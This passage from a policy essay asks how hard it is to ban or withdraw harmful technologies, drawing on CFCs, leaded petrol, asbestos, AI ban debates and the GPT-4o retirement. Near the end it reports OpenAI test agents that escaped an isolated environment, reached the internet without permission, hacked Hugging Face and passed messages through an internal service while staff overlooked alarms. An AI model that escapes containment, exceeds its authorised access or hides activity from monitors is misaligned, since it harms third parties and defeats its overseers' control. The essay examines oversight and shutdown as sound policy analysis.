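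In an oral history from ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories, an American negotiator describes the argument over what to limit. One proposal was to limit each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. European governments wanted to limit only production. Their companies exported about 40 per cent of what they made. Suppose they made 100 units, sold 40 abroad and used 60 at home. If the treaty cut production to 60, they could stop exporting and use as much at home as before, while their foreign customers would lose all 40 units. A limit on consumption would make the Europeans cut their own use as well. The final treaty limited both production and consumption.

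The Protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains that these countries gained no competitive advantage and even lost markets. The ban made staying out cost more than joining, like the penalty for burning in the example of the two countries. The OECD calls the Protocol the first agreement to include trade measures in such a comprehensive policy on a global problem. Poorer countries got about ten extra years to convert their factories, and money from a shared fund to help them do it. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

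The council thinks a complete trade ban would not be practical for carbon. Almost every product uses some fossil fuel, so a ban would stop almost all trade with countries outside the agreement. The threat of a ban was believable for CFCs because they were a small part of the economy.

### The illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 was mainly an ingredient in foam. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found that emissions of it had risen by more than 13,000 tonnes a year, to about a quarter above their average for 2002 to 2012. Old refrigerators and buildings still leak the gas, but those leaks could not explain a rise, so somebody must have been making it after the ban.

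NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* attributes at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mostly Shandong and Hebei. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts the share at around 60 per cent. Journalists and campaigners found factories there using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The discovery alarmed the countries that had paid into the fund because, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The atmosphere is not following protocol* reported, they thought they had paid for a complete phase-out of CFCs.

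China stepped up its inspections. According to the science news service idw, the authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production sites, although inspectors found only a tiny part of what the measurements implied. World emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, concluded that the fall had probably avoided any substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. But the foam still contains gas that will leak for decades, and Montzka's team could only say that the extra amount was between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes.

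The episode supports the condition about enforcement, although a ban on a few large factories still left room for small illegal ones, which official reports did not reveal. Scientists caught the violation because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so they could measure it without asking China for access. Few other hazards can be detected this way.

A legal exemption may do more damage than the illegal factories. The treaty lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators expected little to escape and production to decline. A study in *Nature Communications* from April found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes, rather than the assumed 0.5 per cent. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the researchers expect these emissions to delay recovery outside the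 polar regions by about seven years. The Protocol has still removed nearly 99 per cent of the substances it bans. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that NOAA and NASA attribute the size of this year's hole largely to unusual winds and still expect it to close by the 2070s.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

The six conditions are drawn from only five products. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and the table covers at most five of them. That is too few to show which conditions matter most, or whether some only look important because they tend to occur together. For example, a product with few producers is also easier to police.

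A second problem is that anyone who looks for conditions after learning the outcomes will find some. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each product has a certain feature. The chance that all three phased-out products have it and the other two lack it is one in 32. Someone who tries twenty such features has a 47 per cent chance of finding at least one that sorts the cases perfectly. The conditions here are better supported than that, because the records show refiners, judges and lawyers acting on them. CFCs are only a partial safeguard, though, because their phase-out is so famous that it surely influences which conditions seem natural to look for.

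The judgments in the table are also debatable. Some countries still mine and use asbestos, so a reader could count it as a failure and draw a weaker lesson from it.

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that none of these products could have destroyed the society deciding what to do about it. Britain got asbestos badly wrong for a century and could still correct the mistake. If an AI became able to take control from people, they might not get a second chance. Nuclear weapons come closest to a precedent, and governments have limited their spread without giving them up. Many proposals for governing AI use the nuclear agreements as a model, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that critics often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency's trouble enforcing its own rules.

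### What would have to be replaced?

Whether AI has a substitute depends on what people want to switch off. A company that withdraws one model can usually offer another, perhaps a slightly less capable one. Its customers keep most of the benefit, as drivers did when refiners took the lead out of petrol.

Frontier AI as a whole has no replacement of this kind. If every developer had to stop running its most capable models, a hospital or a software company would have to use weaker programs or hire more people. That would be a nuisance for some tasks, but others would have to be abandoned. In those cases, stopping frontier AI would be more like ending oil use, where the harm comes from burning the product people want.

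Reformulating a product only helps if the new version lacks the fault. Refiners replaced some of the lead in petrol with benzene, which causes cancer, and the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. If misalignment comes from a training method that all developers use, a company that swaps one model for another may keep the same danger. A safe substitute would then depend on research that has not yet succeeded.

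Governments could also ban more capable models and leave the existing ones running. This would be like banning new oil fields, except that existing models would not run out as existing fields do.

### The argument from successful bans

Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, argues in *They ban products, don't they?* that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, is a product, and that societies ban products all the time, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. He is responding to people in the technology business, who often say that nobody can ban progress. He says a seriously harmful product usually faces more and more limits until it becomes illegal in many industries, though he admits that this process is messy and that the evidence takes a while to come in.

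He is right that a ban is possible and that not every new technology is here to stay, but he overstates how reliably bans follow from harm. Tobacco kills more than seven million people a year and is legal almost everywhere. Each of his own two examples took about a century to ban, and by then many users had already found alternatives. Slow, unreliable bans might be acceptable for the harms he mostly has in mind, such as damage to jobs, the arts and politics, which people can see and argue about as they build up. But they would offer little protection against a misaligned AI that does its damage quickly.

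*AI and Asbestos*, an earlier essay by Bjarnason, explains part of the delay. Companies that fought asbestos bans talked about cheap car parts and clean water, and he hears the same argument from programmers who admit that AI does harm but have found a few good uses for it. He says that finding a good use does nothing to prevent the harm elsewhere. This is a fair criticism of people who stop thinking once they have named a benefit, but it doesn't show that benefits never count. The asbestos filters in American chlorine plants, for example, did help to make a chemical that purifies water.

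Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than Bjarnason, because they want to stop a product that does not exist yet. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. American authorities also restrict medicines, housing, nuclear power and dozens of other things, and every state makes hairdressers pass an exam. Yudkowsky and Soares think much of this regulation does more harm than good, but they find it absurd that governments would hold back medicine and housing and not the one technology they expect to kill everyone.

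Most of these examples are rules about who may do something and how, such as exams for hairdressers, rather than bans on the activity. They still show that governments can slow an industry, sometimes for decades, even when the public would benefit from its growth. In June 2026 the US government acted against Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought the reasons were bad but welcomed the precedent.

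The stronger part of the argument is about how much people would have to give up. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a ban on developing more advanced AI could be narrow, leaving chatbots and self-driving cars in use. Hardly anyone has dozens of top-end AI chips at home, and most people would notice only that ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often". The better inspectors could check that nobody was using the chips to build something more dangerous, the more AI services could stay.

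Oil is hard to give up because businesses are built around it. No business depends on a superintelligence, because none exists yet, so a ban would take away only future benefits, though these could be large. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that a ban might block tools that could defend people against new diseases, including a universal vaccine. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow AI for medicine under supervision. They also answer that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills them. That answer is enough for readers who share their near-certainty about the outcome, but anyone less sure has to weigh the possible loss of vaccines against the danger.

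### Refusing a technology before people use it

Governments have occasionally rejected a technology before it came into general use. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred the use of federal money for cloning people, and in January 1998 nineteen European countries signed an agreement to forbid it. Dozens of countries now have laws against it. United Nations members could not agree on a binding treaty because they were divided over cloning embryos for research. The United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists, although scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018.

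Armies gave up blinding lasers at a similarly early stage. By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was advertising one for sale. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning weapons designed to do this. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so they kept nearly everything they valued about the technology. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

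Countries gave up little by refusing human cloning and blinding lasers. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so cloning a person would have been dangerous as well as repugnant to most people, and couples who could not conceive already had other treatments. No country expected human cloning to make it rich or help it win a war. Blinding lasers had some military value, but armies had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier. Superintelligence would be much more tempting, because a country that believed it could control it would expect enormous wealth and power.

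Stronger agreements than these have failed because the weapons they covered had military value. A laboratory accident in 1913 revealed what mustard gas could do, and it was first used in war in 1917. Governments outlawed the use of chemical weapons in 1925, but many countries kept stockpiles, and Iraq used mustard gas in the 1980s. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares several security agreements, attributes this to the treaty's lack of formal verification. Negotiators later rejected inspections, partly because of worries about company secrets, and AI developers would have the same worry.

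The British academic David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Yandell Henderson predicted this for leaded petrol in 1925. Cloning and blinding lasers avoided this problem because the objection to them did not depend on decades of evidence. With superintelligence, experts still disagree about how dangerous it would be.

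Some politicians think they know enough about the dangers of AI to act. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, of the British House of Lords, calls for an international moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, partly because governments have reached agreements on contentious subjects before. US Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

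Others would settle for a delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but could hold it off until 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan, the United States and China would make a deal that each could verify, then use the extra years to learn how to make AI safe. Meanwhile, the economy would keep growing and people would keep using AI. Governments would have to do less than under a permanent ban, but they would still have to prevent cheating for more than a decade.

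### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think drastic measures like these would do harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but slowly, because companies have to build products around it and people have to change how they work. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still said this would take decades. On this view, people stay in control and never trust a system with big tasks if it misbehaves in small ones.

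If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would not achieve its aim. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training is getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to contain the knowledge. Most people would also depend on a handful of models, so one flaw could affect everybody, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer independent researchers could study the models closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also object in principle to a state limiting people's freedom because of a belief that some reasonable people reject.

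They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Society could watch for early signs of trouble, protect whistleblowers and strengthen the systems that attackers might target. They also favour making AI widely available, partly through open-weight models. They admit that wide availability could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever appeared, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

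In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI was abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They say such measures were partly workable for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but that AI has no similar physical bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree and think governments could track high-end chips much as they track uranium.

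Their historical example is encryption, software that scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. In the 1990s the US government restricted its export, wanted a way to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later governments undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The feared product turned out to be worth having. The table has no case like this, because all five of its products really were dangerous.

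If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that society will adopt AI over decades, the history of past products is also a better guide. There would be time for the lawsuits, measurements and better products that eventually removed lead and asbestos.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the timetable and the conclusions drawn from it. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to outgrow the kind of human control that works on weaker systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. AI Futures Project replies that people who are very unsure whether something is safe should not act as if they were sure it is. It gives the example of early March 2020, when many sensible people dismissed the possibility of a worldwide Covid pandemic because it still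 depended on unproven assumptions. It concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the danger until there is proof, but it is a weaker argument for any particular measure. In early 2020 it made sense to buy masks and prepare tests whichever side was right, but closing every school in the world would have needed a stronger case. Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the less burdensome precautions, so the main dispute is over the more burdensome ones.

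Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, the most expensive of these measures, because resilience to anything else is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Resilience does depend on someone being left to recover, and a takeover, unlike a cyberattack, might leave no one. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the falling cost of training, a ban could collapse after a single technical breakthrough, and a society that had relied on it would have no other protection ready.

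## How costly is it to withdraw an AI that people depend on?

Switching off an AI already in use is harder than banning superintelligence, whose benefits nobody has yet, because people have arranged their work, and sometimes their private lives, around the existing AI. They lose whatever it did for them for as long as it stays off. They also face the one-off effort and expense of moving to a substitute, rewriting software or relearning a task they had handed over.

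A good substitute reduces the continuing loss, and preparation can reduce the switching cost. The loss and the cost are hard to measure until someone stops an AI, so most published figures measure how much people use AI.

### How many people and businesses use AI

OpenAI told reporters in December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, up from 100 million in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). More than 100 million users, about one in twelve, now pay, including those with business accounts. The weekly count doesn't measure dependence, because someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as a lawyer who drafts every contract with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often and for more kinds of task over time. That is closer to evidence of dependence, but it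 doesn't show what they would do without ChatGPT.

Many ChatGPT users could switch to a rival. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). The more good rivals an AI has, the less harm is done by withdrawing it, but rivals would be no help if they all had to be withdrawn at once.

In a Census Bureau survey repeated every two weeks, roughly a fifth of American firms say they have recently used AI. Each firm counts equally, regardless of size. The bureau used to ask only about AI used to produce goods or services. When it widened the question to any business function in late 2025, the reported share nearly doubled, though firms' actual use of AI had hardly changed.

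Revenue shows that customers value a product enough to pay for it, but not how hard it would be for them to do without it. PYMNTS, citing the news site The Information, reported that businesses supplied 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and that the company expected half by the end of the year. The same article gave a revenue forecast of $25 billion for 2026, which is lower than other published estimates. A firm that spends a million dollars a year on AI might be able to replace it in a week, or it might have closed the department that used to do the work, and its bill would be the same in both cases. Revenue is a better measure of how much the developer would lose.

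Developers also rely on their own products. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and Anthropic says its model Claude now writes most of the new code in Anthropic's own software. Code that an AI has already written keeps working after the AI stops, and engineers could go back to writing by hand, though more slowly. An emergency would be harder to manage, because a company that halted all its AI systems would lose the tools its engineers normally use to find out what has gone wrong, and they would have to search through code they had not written.

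*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing tasks to AI is not in itself a loss of control, as long as people can still make the decisions, replace the system and change the arrangement. None of the adoption figures measures whether people can still do these things. Billions of people use AI, or soon will, but that does not yet mean they cannot do without it.

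### The first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o

The best-documented withdrawal of a popular model is that of GPT-4o. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's standard model for 451 days (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their choices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. This made the chatbot warm and often flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made the model flatter people absurdly.

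On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users had no transition period and that their old conversations reopened in GPT-5. Other companies' software could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which gives programs direct access to a model.

The protests began within hours. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August every paying user had it again. He also promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it. He later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

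*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, such as seeing it as a friend, 13 per cent described relying on it for work, and about 6 per cent did both. One user, who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business, wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Others complained mainly that nobody had asked them. Lai thinks the forced removal helped turn private grievances into a collective campaign about users' rights, but her data show only that complaints about lost choice and talk of rights tended to appear together.

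The posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. We can't tell from them how common such attachment was, and people often exaggerate on social media. Even so, OpenAI gave way within a day.

OpenAI removed the model partly because GPT-5 was supposed to spare users a confusing menu of models. According to The Decoder, the attempt also came after public reports of psychotic episodes among users. If so, OpenAI brought back a model that it already had safety reasons to withdraw.

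### The second attempt

In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. In October questions about GPT-4o dominated a live session with Altman, who said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. He promised to keep it available to paying adults.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. It offered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as substitutes, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm that it had added in response to the earlier protest.

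The 0.1 per cent figure makes the group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so if OpenAI meant a share of that total, about 900,000 people still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Only paying customers could select it, and 900,000 is nearly 2 per cent of the roughly 50 million individual subscribers. Both figures would be lower if OpenAI meant a share of its daily users.

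OpenAI officials had also said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's harmful effects were hard to contain, according to The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits about ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, including at least one who had killed someone else. A support group had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o.

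Some users argued the opposite. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide and that getting rid of it was evil. A former therapist feared that the withdrawal itself could lead to suicides. These are personal accounts, like many of the claims in the lawsuits, and nobody has measured whether the model saved more people than it harmed. But they are a good reason not to remove such a product overnight if it can safely stay available for a few more weeks.

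More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement of GPT-4o. Users in China wrote to OpenAI's investors, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their 'romantic' companion*. Others tried to build their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in chatbots they had customised. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, one of the two substitutes, on 11 March.

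The withdrawal from the API has been slower. OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice before it removed the chat version of GPT-4o in mid-February, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. OpenAI plans to shut down the oldest remaining version on 23 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a small technology blog, gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o itself.

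The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of models it no longer develops, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). He complained that the company considered GPT-4o too old to offer but too valuable to give away. If OpenAI published the weights, though, it could never withdraw the model again.

The second attempt had advantages over the first: users had some warning, most had already moved to newer models, and OpenAI had adjusted the substitutes to suit the people who objected. The decision doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 900 million in February to more than a billion by the end of August. PYMNTS reports that growth had slowed in the autumn of 2025, after the first protest and as competition increased, but nobody can say how much of the slowdown was due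 to GPT-4o.

Wu studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that a newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for its users. That seems right, but the case also shows that a company can withdraw a model that some users love. Their attachment delayed the decision by about six months, which might be too long for a dangerous AI.

A model might also gain this kind of protection without planning to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts one researcher's warning that a chatbot tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on answers that users preferred, and some of those users then fought to keep it. Their reaction can be explained without assuming that GPT-4o aimed to survive.

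### A blocked chatbot and a lost skill

There is some evidence from Italy of how much workers depend on AI. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for most of April 2023 after an order from the data-protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so the programmers may have managed without ChatGPT or regained access to it. ChatGPT was only a few months old then, and programmers hand much more of their work to AI today.

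In June 2025 a faulty server update disrupted ChatGPT for much of a day. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that investors traded fewer American shares while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some of them used it to make sense of the news. A lasting shutdown would probably be more disruptive than an outage, because people who expect the service back by evening can put off their work.

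A longer shutdown would also test whether people could still do the work themselves. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study covered only examinations that the doctors did without AI. The share of patients in whom they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

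The 19 doctors were experienced, so the result is worrying. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the groups before and after may have differed. The clinics were also busier in the later period, and tired doctors miss more. If the AI did cause the decline, a clinic that switched it off would do worse than before it bought the AI, at least until its doctors had practised without it. Switching it off would have become harder within months, without anyone deciding to depend on it.

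### Collingridge's dilemma

The Polish clinics illustrate the dilemma that Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it does. Years of use provide evidence of the harm, but they also create the kind of lock-in that has kept the world burning fossil fuels.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, because early forecasts of a technology's effects are often wrong. He advised people to prefer technologies whose faults show up quickly and are easy to correct, and to avoid relying too heavily on any one technology. The advice is sensible if the first mistake is survivable, but an AI takeover might not be.

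An invented example shows how much timing matters. Suppose an AI does harm worth 2 a year and brings benefits worth 1, in any unit. Stopping it would make society better off by 1 a year. The table shows how long it takes to recover the switching cost if the AI is stopped early, when that cost is 0.5, or later, when it has grown to 5. The last column is for a company that suffers only 10 per cent of the harm and keeps half the benefit.

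| | Society, early | Society, late | The company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm avoided each year | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Benefit lost each year | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yearly gain from stopping | 1 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Switching cost | 0.5 | 5 | Any |
| Time to recover it | Six months | Five years | Never |

Society should stop the AI in both cases if it looks far enough ahead. But a government that faces an election in four years would not recover the later cost by then. The company loses 0.3 a year by stopping, even if someone else pays the whole switching cost. It would gain from stopping only if it bore more than a quarter of the harm, because the harm is 2 and the company earns 0.5.

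Delay is worse when the harm is uncertain. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the AI does any harm, the expected harm is 1.2 and the expected gain from stopping falls to 0.2 a year. It then takes two and a half years to recover the cost of switching early, and 25 years to recover the cost of switching later. Waiting for better evidence may be reasonable while the switching cost stays low, but not if waiting raises it tenfold.

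If everyone agreed that the AI would cause a catastrophe, with harm worth 100 a year, the harm avoided by shutting it down would exceed even a switching cost of 5 in under three weeks. Dependence is therefore most likely to prevent a shutdown when the harm is moderate or the evidence is disputed, as it is for most warnings about misaligned AI.

### How fast should a society adopt a risky technology?

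*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new one will lead to a disaster, but the more capable it has become, the more damage a disaster would do. Sectors that had switched would then want to go back to the old technology, but some would be unable to. One of the paper's examples is schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

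Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the estimated chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 per cent, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimate falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year is greater than the loss it risks. That expected loss is

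μ × λ × η × L,

where μ is the current chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster arrives, η is the chance of being stuck afterwards and L is the total future loss from being stuck. With the example's starting values, the first three multiply to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.005. The sector should switch only if this year's gain exceeds half a per cent of L.

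The least dangerous sectors pass this test first, and the others follow as confidence grows, so gradual adoption is best. If every sector switched at once and the disaster came, many would be unable to switch back. Gradual adoption would still bring some of the benefits while people learned about the risks.

In the model, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The future damage from being stuck with the technology grows along with its abilities, while waiting a year loses only that year's extra output. Suppose the damage is worth 1 in the first year, and we discount the future at 4 per cent a year. If the damage grows by 2.6 per cent a year, its total present value is 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8 per cent a year, the total is 500.

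In the paper's example, full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one. The safest sectors should adopt the faster technology earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it overtakes the old technology sooner. But the dangerous sectors should wait longer than they would for the slower one.

The result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The long delays also depend on the choice of numbers. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old, so there is little to gain at first by switching. The model also has society learning about the danger at the same speed however few people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, in which case experimenting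 in a few sectors would make sense. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for making AI widely available relies partly on that kind of learning.

The paper is more persuasive when it argues that companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage, as the company in the table does. A tax on use could correct this. If the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, a government could keep the technology out of those sectors until the risk looks low enough.

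The formula also gives people who are keen on AI a reason to make it easy to withdraw. Cutting the chance of being stuck from a half to a quarter would halve the gain needed to justify switching, so a society that can easily go back can justify adopting AI sooner.

### Keeping a way back

The simplest precaution is to have a fallback that can do the job if the AI stops, such as an earlier model, a competitor's model, ordinary software or a person. OpenAI already provides a basic version of this. When it retired GPT-4o, it automatically moved conversations and customised chatbots to newer models. Its list of planned shutdowns for developers names a replacement for each model, and it gave six months' notice for several image models due to shut down on 1 December 2026.

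This works well for routine withdrawals, but nobody would get six months' notice in an emergency. Customers can also arrange to use a second developer's model, in case the replacement has the same fault as the original. If the second developer's model has the fault too, customers need a fallback that does not rely on frontier AI.

Some industries already have to plan for losing computer systems they rely on. Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks and insurers to have exit plans for the outside computing services that support their important work, and to test their plans for handling disruption. American hospitals must have a plan for working without electronic records, and many keep paper forms. These rules would make a shutdown less damaging wherever they cover a job that AI now does, although they were not written with misaligned AI in mind.

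Other organisations deliberately practise old skills. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. In 2015 the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly in case an attack disabled satellite navigation. Doctors who use AI to find growths could likewise do some examinations without it. Such practice takes time and may make the work slightly worse on those days, so a firm under pressure from competitors will be tempted to skip it.

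A plan that nobody has tried may fail when it is needed. Netflix, the video service, wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to find the weak points. This helps make the service able to survive the loss of a machine, the same robustness that Sourbut thought would make AI hard to unplug. In a rehearsal for an AI shutdown, people would have to check that the AI really stops and that its users can carry on without it. There is little public evidence that developers or their large customers have tried this with every model they use. A hospital could start by switching off its AI for one afternoon a month and noting which tasks its staff could no longer do.

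## Would anyone know in time, and who could order a shutdown?

Even a hospital that has rehearsed a shutdown needs someone to notice the danger and someone with the authority to act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it had turned off some of their usual safeguards and put them in an isolated environment. The agents got out and searched the internet for anything that would help them with the test. Nobody had asked them to attack another company, and OpenAI describes their behaviour as misaligned.

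### How OpenAI found out

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders, then announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were the attackers until 20 July, after a separate alarm inside its network.

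That was nine days after the attack began, but OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and a team at the company noticed. OpenAI let the evaluation run, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about another test. Staff traced the alarm to the agents and advised that there was no need to stop them.

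In early July the agents used one internal service so heavily that it broke down. Engineers shut the service off after finding that agents had taken control of it. But the managers handling the failure did not know that agents had been using the service to exchange messages, or why that mattered. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Sabin (2026) concludes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner. It also says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in (quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*). That may be true, but it is easier to design monitoring that would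 have caught a past attack than monitoring that will catch the next one.

### Why people ignore alarms

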